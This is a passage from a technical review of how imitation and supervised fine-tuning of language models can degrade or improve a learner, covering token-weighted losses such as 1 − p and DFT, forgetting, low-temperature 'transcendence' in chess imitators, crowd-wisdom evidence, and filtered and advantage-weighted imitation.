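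The test had only 30 problems, and the model attempted each three times. It got six of the 90 attempts right before training and 17 after studying the worked solutions. The apparent harm from the official solutions amounts to one or two attempts, so it is safer to conclude that they didn't help. Language models, including GPT-4o mini itself, also helped write the worked solutions by expanding the transcripts before people edited them. This might have made the text more familiar to the student as well as more complete.

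*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two teachers that differ mainly in how much they write. Both were versions of Qwen3-8B with almost identical accuracy (58.98% and 58.92%), but one had been trained with a penalty for long answers. The ordinary teacher's student reached 58.96%, while the terse teacher's student reached only 56.88%. The method was reinforcement learning guided by the teacher's preferences, so the effect may differ in size under supervised fine-tuning.

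### What the teacher and student can both do

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already argued that copying a good teacher can make a student fail. In his example, from Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a person stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot can also stack them, but it needs ten seconds. Because it can imitate the person's failures almost perfectly but can't match the fast successes, its closest imitation is to fail every time.

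The usual imitation loss shows why. If q is the probability the robot gives to each outcome, the loss is

−0.95 ln q(fast success) − 0.05 ln q(failure).

The robot can't make fast success any more likely, so it can reduce the loss only by failing more often. Slow success would be useful, but it never appears in the recordings, so it doesn't reduce the loss. A language model is in a similar position when it abandons its own effective method for one it can't use.

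Christiano's companion essay on Arbital, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, describes what such a student can learn as the "intersection" of its abilities and the teacher's, which can be much smaller than either. If a person can only walk and a robot can only crawl, both can move, but the intersection contains no way of moving. More formally, a task is outside the intersection if a judge trying to tell the student and teacher apart by how they do it can divide all the successful methods into two groups, one with no methods the teacher can learn and the other with none the student can learn.

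Christiano proposes that the teacher make its work look as much like the student's as possible while still completing the task. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) tests something close to this by training the teacher before the student learns from it. One method raised the student's accuracy from 30.2% to 33.1%. Another, which trained the teacher to copy the student's probabilities directly, raised it to 38.5%. But with more training, that teacher also learned the student's errors, so it no longer met Christiano's condition that the teacher still succeed at the task, and it became a poor source of examples.

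Unlike Christiano's robot, which can never learn to stack quickly, a language model can learn new methods, so its overlap with a teacher can grow. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes measuring whether a particular solution is within the student's reach by showing the student part of the teacher's correct reasoning, letting it continue, and counting how often it gets the right answer.

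## Does the usual training loss make the damage worse?

The same demonstrations can help or harm a model depending on the training loss. The usual loss, negative log-likelihood, concentrates on the tokens that the model finds least likely. When a capable model copies a less reliable demonstrator, many of those tokens are ones it was right to avoid. Several research groups have achieved large gains on maths problems by changing only the loss. But the same change can severely hurt performance when the model knows little about the task.

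### Which tokens get the most weight

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. If the demonstrated token has logit z and probability p, then raising z raises p at the rate

dp/dz = p(1 − p).

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, study a family of losses with an adjustable exponent a:

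f(p) = (1 − p^a) / a.

As a approaches zero, this becomes −log p, the usual loss. When a is 1, it is simply 1 − p. The slope of f with respect to p is −p^(a−1), so by the chain rule

df/dz = −p^(a−1) × p(1 − p) = −p^a(1 − p).

To lower the loss, training raises the demonstrated token's logit in proportion to p^a(1 − p). For the usual loss, this weight is 1 − p.

| Learner's probability for the token | Usual loss (a → 0) | Loss 1 − p (a = 1) | a = 10 |
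|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | almost 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | almost 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.002 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.035 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.009 |

With the usual loss, a token to which the model assigns a probability of 1% gets about two and a half times as much weight as a token at 60%. With the loss 1 − p, where p is that probability, the 1% token gets about a twenty-fourth as much weight as the 60% token.

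In the quiz, the tutor slips 30% of the time and the learner starts at 90% accuracy. Under the usual loss, each slip has a weight of 0.9 and each correct answer a weight of 0.1. The slips contribute 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 to the average update and the correct answers only 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the learner gets worse. Under the 1 − p loss, slips and correct answers both have a weight of 0.09. The correct answers outweigh the slips because there are more of them, and the learner improves beyond 90%.

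The average of 1 − p is lowest when the learner always gives the tutor's most common answer. If the tutor made the same mistake 60% of the time on some type of question, this loss would train the learner to make it every time. It also makes the learner overconfident, whereas the usual loss is lowest when the learner's probabilities match how often the tutor gives each answer.

### Strong and weak prior knowledge

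Li and colleagues compared these losses using eight base models and 27 benchmarks. They arranged the tasks by how well the models could already predict the demonstrations. Before training, the average probability of a demonstrated token was about 0.8 in maths, between 0.50 and 0.59 in medicine, and at most 0.07 in figfont puzzles, where the model must read large letters made of keyboard characters.

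The maths experiments used 67,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath, a collection of problems from several sources, as training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was also trained with a version of the usual loss that ignores any token with a probability below 20%.

| Benchmark | Before training | Usual loss | Usual loss, ignoring unlikely tokens | Loss 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.38 | 51.90 | 67.85 | 68.47 |
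| Minerva Math | 13.66 | 18.88 | 32.47 | 31.99 |
| OlympiadBench | 16.36 | 17.37 | 33.90 | 32.26 |
| AIME24 | 6.04 | 2.70 | 8.76 | 8.75 |
| AMC23 | 24.69 | 22.50 | 47.81 | 41.09 |
| Average | 20.23 | 22.67 | 38.16 | 36.51 |

Ordinary SFT raised the average by 2.4 points but lowered the scores on two competitions, AIME24 and AMC23. The AIME24 result rests on little data. The model attempted each of 30 problems 16 times, and its correct attempts fell from 29 to 13, a drop of 16, which is the number of attempts at a single problem. However, *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had already reported drops on both tests, from 6.68 to 2.48 on AIME24 and from 27.96 to 26.09 on AMC23. In both studies, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also got worse on AIME24, AMC23 and OlympiadBench. Li and colleagues largely copied the earlier set-up, so the agreement shows that the result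 is repeatable, but not that it would hold under other training conditions.

Some of the gains probably come from the models learning to present answers properly. These were base models, and one of them, LLaMA-3.1-8B, scored below 2% on MATH-500 before training. Better presentation could raise an average score enough to hide some loss of skill.

Ignoring the unlikely tokens worked about as well as changing the loss, which suggests that those tokens were the problem. In another test on the 1.5B model, Li and colleagues sorted the training tokens by the probability the model gave them before training. They attribute most of the usual loss's poor performance to the least likely 10%. Training on only the most likely 10% gave the best results, whichever loss they used.

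On the figfont puzzles, the ranking reversed, and 1 − p, the loss that protects a knowledgeable model, did the damage. Qwen2.5-7B solved none of the puzzles before training, 35.2% after training with the usual loss, and none after training with 1 − p. On a measure that gives partial credit for similar text, the usual loss raised the model's score from 44.92 to 82.48, while 1 − p lowered it to 10.15.

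The usual loss also did better than 1 − p on questions in seven languages in which the models had little ability, including Yoruba and Nepali. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 7.7 to 16.2 with the usual loss and to 13.3 with 1 − p. In medicine, the two losses gave similar results.

Model size seems to matter too. On general chat, judges preferred the 1 − p version to the usual version 41% of the time for a 3-billion-parameter model and 57.5% of the time for a 14-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues say that only size varied in this comparison, but they also used a lower learning rate for the larger models, which may explain part of the trend.

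### How much depends on errors in the demonstrations

Even for a strong model, 1 − p may not be the better loss. Li and colleagues prove that it is better for strong models in a simplified setting, at the start of training, and their proof requires some of the demonstrated tokens to be wrong. If every token were right, the usual loss would be better by the same equations.

Their experiment with OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fits this. Qwen2.5-14B scored about 82% before training. With correct training answers, it scored 95.0% under the usual loss and 93.4% under 1 − p. When the researchers introduced errors into the training answers, it scored 27.0% under the usual loss and 91.6% under 1 − p.

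This is a much clearer case of bad examples harming a capable model than any from Go, summarisation, chat or translation, but the errors were artificial and the size of the fall is puzzling. Li and colleagues describe the errors as small, and a model that exactly copied a usually correct teacher would also usually be correct. The score of 27% is close to guessing among four options, which suggests that something besides faithful copying went wrong.

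Better demonstrations can prevent the harm without changing the loss. Wu, Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, after removing those with wrong answers. This time, ordinary SFT lowered none of the five maths scores and raised the average from 15.92 to 29.16. Changing the loss raised the average further, to 38.19.

The contrast is similar in programming. When Wu, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on highly rated answers to general prompts, ordinary SFT lowered its score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from 62.2 to 54.9. Li and colleagues trained the same model on examples written for coding, and the same loss raised its score from 61.6 to 80.4. With the 1 − p loss, the model scored 67.7 in the first study and 83.5 in the second. Switching datasets therefore made a bigger difference than switching losses,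 though the two studies also used different training settings.

### The same correction from reinforcement learning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues arrived at the loss 1 − p by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning. Suppose the learner writes its own answers and earns a reward only when it produces the demonstrated one. To match the average SFT update, that reward must be 1/p, where p is the learner's probability of producing the demonstrated answer. A demonstration with a probability of 1% earns a reward of 100, while one with a probability of 60% earns about 1.67.

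Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) multiplies the usual loss by p, the probability the model gives the demonstration, which makes the reward 1 for every demonstration. DFT treats this multiplier as a constant when computing gradients, so the update is the same as if the loss were 1 − p. In practice, it does this separately for each token.

The researchers argue that the factor of 1/p makes updates for unlikely answers too large and training unstable. But the slope of p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), so multiplying by 1/p gives a weight of 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. The more convincing objection to the usual loss is that unlikely tokens account for so much of the update.

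Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from demonstrations that someone has already filtered for success. Let u be the learner's probability of producing a demonstration divided by the probability under the policy that produced it. The learner's expected reward is then the average of u over the original policy's attempts, counting failures as zero. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out the next step, which uses the inequality

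u ≥ 1 + ln u.

Replacing u with the right-hand side gives a lower bound on the expected reward, and SFT increases this bound. The two sides are equal when u is 1, but at u = 0.1 the right-hand side is −1.3. The bound therefore becomes less useful as the learner moves away from the original policy.

Qin and Springenberg tighten it by weighting each demonstration by u, so those the learner has become unlikely to produce count for less. According to *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), the method keeps the weights between 0.2 and 1.8, so every demonstration still counts.

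Wu, Zhou and colleagues compared Qin and Springenberg's method with DFT on five models. DFT had the higher average on four, but on Qwen2.5-Math-7B it averaged 37.15 to the other method's 39.60. On AIME24, that model scored 16.46 with Qin and Springenberg's method, 8.56 with DFT and 6.68 untrained. DFT's lead on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was 1.3 points in one table and 0.4 in another, so the comparison doesn't establish a clear winner.

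### Unlikely tokens and forgetting

Unlikely tokens may also cause a model to lose skills unrelated to its new training. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on human solutions to Python problems, then tested them on maths, science questions and database queries. They compared ordinary SFT with a version that skipped every token with a probability below 40% (a perplexity, or 1/p, above 2.5), which was roughly a fifth to a quarter of all tokens.

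Ordinary SFT lowered Llama 3 8B's scores on the other tasks by an average of 34.7% of their original values, compared with 0.2% when the unlikely tokens were removed. On the Python problems it had trained on, the model improved by 3.2% with those tokens removed and got 2.2% worse with ordinary SFT.

For the smaller Gemma 2 2B, though, most of the benefit came from skipping a quarter of the tokens, whichever they were. Ordinary SFT reduced its other scores by 38.2%, and skipping the unlikely tokens eliminated that drop. In the two control experiments, skipping a random quarter of the tokens reduced the drop to 8.6%, and skipping the most likely quarter reduced it to 7.9%. The choice of tokens mattered more on the Python problems, where skipping the unlikely ones left Gemma's score unchanged, while the two controls lowered it by 15.6% and 18.7%.

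A much lower learning rate also reduced the forgetting, to 1.6% for Llama and 4.7% for Gemma. This could be because the weights changed less, but the size of the change can't be the only factor. Training Gemma on solutions it had rephrased changed its weights about as much as training on the human originals, yet its other scores fell by only 3.2%.

Many of the unlikely tokens may reflect style. Wu, Zhou and colleagues found that the tokens with the lowest probabilities after DFT were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. A model that doesn't learn these tokens can keep its own phrasing while learning the rest of the solution. This fits the evidence that training on an unfamiliar style can harm a model even when the teacher's solutions are correct.

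### Protecting the learner's own mistakes

The learner may give a demonstrated token a low probability because the demonstrator is wrong or because the learner is wrong. A loss that depends only on that probability gives the token the same weight in both cases, so a loss that limits the effect of the demonstrator's mistakes also does less to correct the learner's own confident errors.

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The tutor always gives the right one, and the learner gives it with probability p, which starts at 1%. At the same small learning rate, the loss 1 − p needs about 19 times as many steps as the usual loss to raise p to 50%.

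Losses that favour likely tokens even more strongly can make such errors worse. If a learner is right 30% of the time and its tutor 70%, then with a = 10 the tutor's correct answers contribute about 0.000003 to the average update and the tutor's slips contribute 0.0025. Training therefore makes this learner slip more often, even though most of the demonstrations are correct.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues saw a failure of this kind on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had asked. Ordinary SFT raised a model's score from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. They attribute the drop to DFT reinforcing predictions to which the model already assigns high probability. Li and colleagues likewise warn that a model's probabilities are a poor guide to its ability when it is confidently wrong.

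Several newer methods try to keep some of the usual loss's power to correct mistakes:

- TALR, the method recommended in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, gives less weight to unlikely tokens. The version tested in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) never lets the weight fall below 0.01.
- Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, give the most weight to tokens of medium probability. They report better results than weighting by likelihood alone, and less forgetting than with ordinary SFT.
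- *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) measures the gap between the demonstrated token's logit and that of its strongest competitor, and concentrates on tokens where the gap is close to a chosen value.

None of these rules checks whether the demonstrated token is correct. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that representative methods, including DFT, multiply each token's loss by a non-negative number. They can therefore ignore a mistaken token but can't teach the learner to avoid it. That would require outside information about how good the action was, such as its advantage.

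### Why whole-text perplexity is a poor guide

The evidence is mixed on whether texts with higher perplexity do more damage, as one might expect if unlikely tokens cause it. Wu, Tam and colleagues found that they did when training Llama on Python solutions from different sources. But perplexity predicted damage poorly in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, where number lists had higher perplexity than chat replies but did less damage.

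Perplexity is an average over a whole text, so it doesn't show whether the text contains a few very unlikely tokens or many moderately unlikely ones. If every token has a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2. It is also about 2 if 85% of the tokens are certain and the other 15% have a probability of 1%. A rule that skips tokens with a probability below 20% would leave the first text unchanged and remove 15% of the tokens in the second.

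Wu, Zhou and colleagues tested whether weighting each solution as a whole could replace weighting each token separately. One version weighted each solution by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which is 1 divided by its perplexity. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 17.21 on the maths tests, compared with 18.01 for ordinary SFT and 31.58 for token weighting.

The number lists may be relatively harmless because the learner has no strong preference for them to override. The usual loss lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. If the demonstrated token has a probability of 1% and the learner's most likely token has 95%, the most likely token is pushed down with a weight of 0.95. If a hundred numbers are equally likely, each of the others is pushed down with a weight of only 0.01. The demonstrated token is equally surprising in both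 cases, but only the first update opposes a confident prediction. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* describes a method called EAFT that reduces the weight of an unlikely token when the learner is confident in a different one. Again, this protects the learner's confident predictions whether or not they are correct.

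## When can a pure imitator beat everyone it learned from?

In the quiz, the loss 1 − p made the learner outperform its tutor by pushing it towards the tutor's most common answer. The usual loss can do the same if the trained model always gives its most likely answer instead of sampling. Neither approach needs a reward or an answer key, but both work only when the most common answer is a good one.

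### How the likeliest answer becomes a vote

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, define what it means for an imitator to beat its sources. Suppose there are k demonstrators, and demonstrator i gives answer y to question x with probability f_i(y|x). Each training example comes from a demonstrator chosen at random. With unlimited data, the usual loss is lowest when the learner reproduces the demonstrators' average:

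f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x).

Let R be the average reward over the test questions. The learner "transcends" its demonstrators if

R(learner) > the largest R(f_i),

so it has to beat the best of them, not just the typical one.

A model that exactly copies the average of its demonstrators can't beat the best of them, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. To beat the best demonstrator, a learner has to depart from the probabilities it learned, and Zhang and colleagues do this by lowering the sampling temperature.

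Sampling at temperature T usually means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone, and a temperature near zero almost always produces the likeliest answer. (The proofs in *Transcendence* use a slightly different formula with the same limit at zero.)

Take a chess position with five plausible moves. The demonstrators find the best move half the time and play each of the other four 12.5% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the learner squares these probabilities, so it plays the best move with probability

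0.5² / (0.5² + 4 × 0.125²) = 0.25 / 0.3125 = 80%.

Now suppose that the demonstrators find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise all make the same mistake.

| Sampling rule | Best move, errors spread over four moves | Best move, one shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 50% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 80% | 31% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Always the likeliest move | 100% | 0% |

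Lowering the temperature makes the first learner better than its demonstrators and the second one worse.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner beats its best demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if it would beat that demonstrator by always choosing the most likely answer. Choosing the most likely answer amounts to a vote in which each demonstrator splits one vote among the possible answers according to how often they give each one, and the answer with the largest total wins. The researchers call this a majority vote, but the winner doesn't need a majority. If errors are spread evenly over four other moves, the best move wins as long as the demonstrators choose it more than 20% of the time on average.

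A vote can pick the best move even when every voter is usually wrong. Suppose one player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise moves the queen to a bad square, while a second player also finds it 40% of the time but otherwise makes a bad rook move. If either player always made their most frequent move, they would blunder every time. Averaging the two players' move frequencies gives the best move 40% and each blunder 30%, so the best move wins the vote.

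### Training on weak chess players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers, with 50 million parameters each, on written records of games from Lichess, a free chess site. They capped the ratings of the players in the training data at 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned only to continue the game records, which did not include images of the board, the players' ratings or the rules.

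The researchers tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5 and rated the models by having them play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They beat their caps only at low temperatures. Elsewhere the paper rates the model capped at 1000 at about 1450, which is still 450 points above the best player it learned from. By the Elo formula, it should score more than 90% against that player.

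Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Across 100 games played by the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. By Stockfish's estimate, the average chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points, but in some positions it rose by more than five. We would expect this pattern from a vote, which matters most in positions where some of the players would have made a serious mistake.

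The model capped at 1500 did not beat its cap. Zhang and colleagues think its data was not diverse enough. They measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that had come up more than 100 times, using entropy adjusted for the number of legal moves. The variety fell as the cap rose. Their explanation is that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in this way.

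This is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak. Positions that recur so often come mostly from openings and endgames, and the entropy measure treats a choice between two good moves the same as a choice between a good move and a blunder. The researchers did not vary the diversity of the games while keeping the players' skill constant. Both successful models also stopped at around 1500, so a small network playing without a board may struggle to get much further, whatever it learns from.

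They did control diversity in a simulation, where five artificial demonstrators sorted data into ten classes using noisy versions of the correct rule. The learner beat the best demonstrator when the demonstrators differed a lot and the temperature was low. In another experiment, several language models answered reading-comprehension questions better at low temperatures. That experiment didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text, so it doesn't show that the models surpassed those people.

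A similar effect might explain why the translation model ALMA scored higher than the human translations it had learned from. The individual errors of many translators could have cancelled out, although ALMA's developers did not test this.

### Learning from one person's good days

Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner can beat even a single demonstrator who usually chooses the best answer and sometimes picks one at random. Sampling from the learner at a low enough temperature almost eliminates the random choices.

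Whenever the quiz tutor is wrong, it makes the same mistake, so its errors are not random. But if it answers every type of question correctly 70% of the time, the right answer is still the most common one for each type, and a learner that always gives its most likely answer scores 100%. If the tutor is always right on seven types of question and always wrong on the other three, the learner repeats those errors and scores 70%. The tutor's average score is 70% in both cases.

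The sampling rule also affects how harmful imitation appears. When the tutor slips occasionally, training lowers the learner's accuracy from 90% to 70% at temperature 1, but its most likely answer is correct both before and after training. But if the tutor is consistently wrong about three types of question, enough training will make the learner wrong about them at any temperature.

Engineers saw imitators improve on individual people long before language models. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) used flight simulator logs to build a decision tree that could fly the plane. A decision tree typically outputs the most common action among similar recorded situations, which works like a vote. Researchers who train such imitators call it the "clean-up effect" when the copy flies better than the pilot.

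### Combining specialists

Demonstrators can also know different things. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways for an imitator to surpass its sources. "Skill denoising" is the vote described above. In "skill selection", the learner picks up each subject from the people who know it best. In "skill generalization", it combines several people's knowledge to answer a question that none of them could.

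They tested all three with a large set of invented facts about fictional people and places, which no pretrained model could already know. Simulated writers, each with their own true and false beliefs, produced paragraphs about these facts, and they trained a language model on the paragraphs. In the denoising test, each writer knew as little as 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such writers answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, it was only about as accurate as the writers.

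Selection can work even at temperature 1. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about medicine 30% of the time, and a doctor is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 60%. If each of them writes 80% of the training examples in their own field, an exact copy of the combined examples is right with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%

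in both fields. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' proof that an exact copy can't win, because the proof assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to have answered each question. If the lawyer and the doctor each wrote half the examples in both fields, the copy would score 60%, the same as they do.

For two demonstrators a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the learner can beat both at temperature 1 only if

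the average of (r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) is greater than zero.

Here r_a is a's expected reward on a question, and g_a is the probability that a wrote the training example for it. Each person has to write more, on the whole, about the things they know better than the other person. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were better at both subjects and wrote more about both, the average would be positive, but the learner would still do worse than the lawyer because it also imitates the doctor's examples.

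In the experiment on selection, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy with enough writers, even when each knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy rose as the writers kept more closely to what they knew. Some of the success probably also came from voting, because the model gave its most likely answer and the writers' false beliefs were random.

Voting can pick out a specialist's answer even when everyone else also writes about the subject. Suppose ten people answer a question with five options, and one knows the answer while the other nine guess at random. The right answer gets 28% of the vote on average and each wrong one gets 18%, because the guesses are spread evenly across the options. If the other nine shared a misconception, they would outvote the specialist.

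Generalization is harder because it requires combining facts that no single writer knew. One writer might know who wrote a book and another might know where that author was born, but neither could say where the book's author was born. A model with a billion parameters learned nearly all of the single facts, but it correctly answered only 34% of questions that combined facts from different writers. A simple shortcut based on which names tended to appear together scored 20%. More varied phrasing in the training data raised the model's score to 37%, and letting it write out the intermediate step raised the score above 60%. These writers had no false beliefs, so the test shows that a model can combine correct knowledge, but not that it can do so when its sources are often wrong.

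Some engineers build the selection step into the system instead of leaving the model to learn it from mixed data. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes chess models that each specialise in one grandmaster's play, and a learned router that chooses among them. The combination scored up to three points higher on the study's measure of playing strength than a model made by averaging the specialists' weights. Because the system combines several imitators, this result is better evidence that choosing between specialists helps than that a single model learns to choose through ordinary imitation training.

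### How often people make different mistakes

Each of these routes works only if the demonstrators' errors, or gaps in knowledge, differ from one person or occasion to the next. Chess players only partly meet this condition.

The best evidence comes from Maia, a family of chess programs that imitate people. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes nine versions, each trained on 12 million games between players within a narrow range of ratings. Maia doesn't search ahead and always plays the move it predicts is most likely. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* (Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues) reports that each version plays better than the players it learned from, and compares Maia to a committee whose members' individual mistakes tend to average out.

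But the vote leaves many mistakes in place. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away a queen, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time. Maia plays the move it predicts, so in those cases it would have made the same blunder. CSSLab (2020), the Toronto group behind Maia, found that players at each level have a recognisable style, including characteristic errors. The group had thought that weak players might simply mix good moves with random blunders. It also notes that the same person may play a different move when a position comes up again, so averaging could still remove some of one player's slips.

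*Introducing Maia-3* (Ashton Anderson, 2026) reports that the newest Maia model predicts 57.1% of human moves on a standard test, up from 51.6% for the first. This figure includes correct predictions of good moves as well as mistakes, so it doesn't show how many mistakes players share.

People also tend to go wrong on the same images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, showed people pictures for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among 16 categories. They measured how far two people's errors coincided using

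κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

where two people agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ averaged 0.331 between people. For two people who are each right 75% of the time, this would mean both being wrong on about 12% of images, twice the 6% expected by chance.

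That doesn't necessarily make a vote fail, because two people can both misidentify a picture of a cat without both calling it a dog. Copying several models instead of several people could be worse. Two image-recognition networks in the same study, one designed to resemble the brain, had a κ of 0.711. Those networks are old, and language models may differ.

Studies of crowds making numerical estimates are not encouraging either. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) examined almost 10,000 cases in which professional forecasters predicted an economic indicator. The crowd rarely beat every individual, and it beat most of them in under 70% of cases. It rarely beat everyone partly because someone in a large group will often land very close to the right number by luck, but an imitator only has to beat the demonstrator with the best average over many questions. The second result is harder to dismiss, and *On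 the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) concludes that cancelling errors can't be the general explanation for accurate crowds.

Accuracy can also vary greatly between similar tasks. In *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020), a crowd underestimated the length of a paper strip by 1.8% and the number of pages in a book by 28.4%. The paper argues that crowds owe their reputation for wisdom to the attention their successes get. These studies averaged numbers instead of counting votes, but neither method removes a bias that everyone shares.

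A crowd can answer a hard question correctly if the people who don't know the answer guess at random, because the few who do know can still decide the vote. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* studied groups whose members could influence one another, and found that a group's accuracy depended strongly on how likely people were to answer a question confidently but wrongly, which is different from how difficult the question was.

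When a question has only two possible answers, everyone who gets it wrong gives the same wrong answer. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (2013) traces this problem to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a large enough majority vote is almost always right. If each is slightly more likely to be wrong, the vote can be much less accurate than any of them. With 1,001 independent voters who are each right 45% of the time, the majority is right less than 0.1% of the time. Collecting more demonstrations from such people would make an imitator more certain of the wrong answer.

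## Can filtering or weighting demonstrations keep the good and drop the bad?

A vote among demonstrators favours whatever they do most often, whether or not it works. If the demonstrations come with scores, training can favour what worked, even when it was rare. The simplest way is to discard the poor demonstrations. A gentler way is to give better actions more weight in the imitation loss. Both can make a learner better than its demonstrators, but neither accounts for how good the learner already was.

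### Keeping the best attempts

Filtered imitation ranks the recorded attempts by return, keeps the top fraction and trains on those as usual. Suppose the quiz tutor's mistakes are random, and we keep only the ten-question quizzes on which the tutor scored at least 9. About 15% of the quizzes qualify, and 92% of their answers are right. A learner that copies these answers becomes much more accurate than the tutor and slightly more accurate than the 90% learner was at the start.

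The discarded quizzes, however, contain about 80% of the tutor's correct answers. The method also works less well on longer tasks, because random slips average out. On hundred-question quizzes, the best 15% of quizzes average only about 77% correct, so copying them would make the 90% learner worse. Grading every answer separately would avoid both problems, but many tasks provide only a final score, such as a win or a loss.

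In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) keep all the attempts but train more often on those with high returns. They sort the attempts into bins by return. The chance of picking a bin falls exponentially with its distance from the best return in the data, and a correction stops bins with very few attempts from dominating.

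Their policies also take a target return as an input, so a user can ask for a better result than any in the recordings, but such requests can make performance collapse. The researchers combined their weighting with a penalty that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. On locomotion tasks from D4RL, a public collection of recorded attempts at simulated control tasks, the combination raised scores by 18% for one type of policy and 8% for another.

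### Weighting each action by its advantage

A return describes a whole attempt, including its mistakes. Advantage weighting scores the individual actions instead. For one situation, write μ(a) for the probability that the demonstrators take action a, A(a) for its advantage over their average action, and π(a) for the probability under the new policy. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, look for the policy with the highest expected advantage that stays close to the data. This amounts to maximising

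Σ π(a) A(a) − b Σ π(a) log( π(a) / μ(a) ).

The second sum is the KL divergence from the new policy to the demonstrators' policy, and b sets the price of moving away from them. Setting the derivative for each π(a) to zero, while keeping the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

log( π(a) / μ(a) ) = A(a)/b + a constant,

and therefore

π(a) = μ(a) exp( A(a)/b ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To train a network towards this target, Peng and colleagues minimise the KL divergence from the target to the network's policy. Leaving out Z, this means maximising the average, over the demonstrations, of

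exp( A(a)/b ) log π(a).

This is the usual imitation loss with a weight on each demonstrated action. When b is very large, all the weights are close to 1 and the method is plain imitation, but when b is small, the best actions get most of the weight.

In longer tasks, the derivation also assumes the learner will reach the same situations as those recorded. This is reasonable only if the learner stays close to the demonstrators, which is another reason for the penalty.

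Suppose the demonstrators choose among three actions worth 0, 1 and 2 points, and take them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The demonstrators average 0.5 points.

| b | Action worth 0 | Action worth 1 | Action worth 2 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (plain imitation) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 27% | 66% | 1.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 5% | 95% | 1.94 |

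Weighting more than doubles the average at b = 1 and more than triples it at b = 0.5. But a learner that began with an average of 1.8 would get worse in both cases. The formula doesn't include the learner's original policy, because the penalty measures distance from the demonstrators, so every learner trained to completion ends up at the same target. That target's average exceeds 1.8 only if b is about 0.36 or lower.

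In the quiz, too, the target at b = 1 is right 86% of the time, better than the tutor's 70% but worse than the learner's original 90%.

Weighting also can't introduce an action the demonstrators never took. If a fourth action is worth 10 points but μ(a) is zero, its weighted probability is zero for every b. A learner that had already discovered this action would learn to stop using it.

### Where the advantages come from

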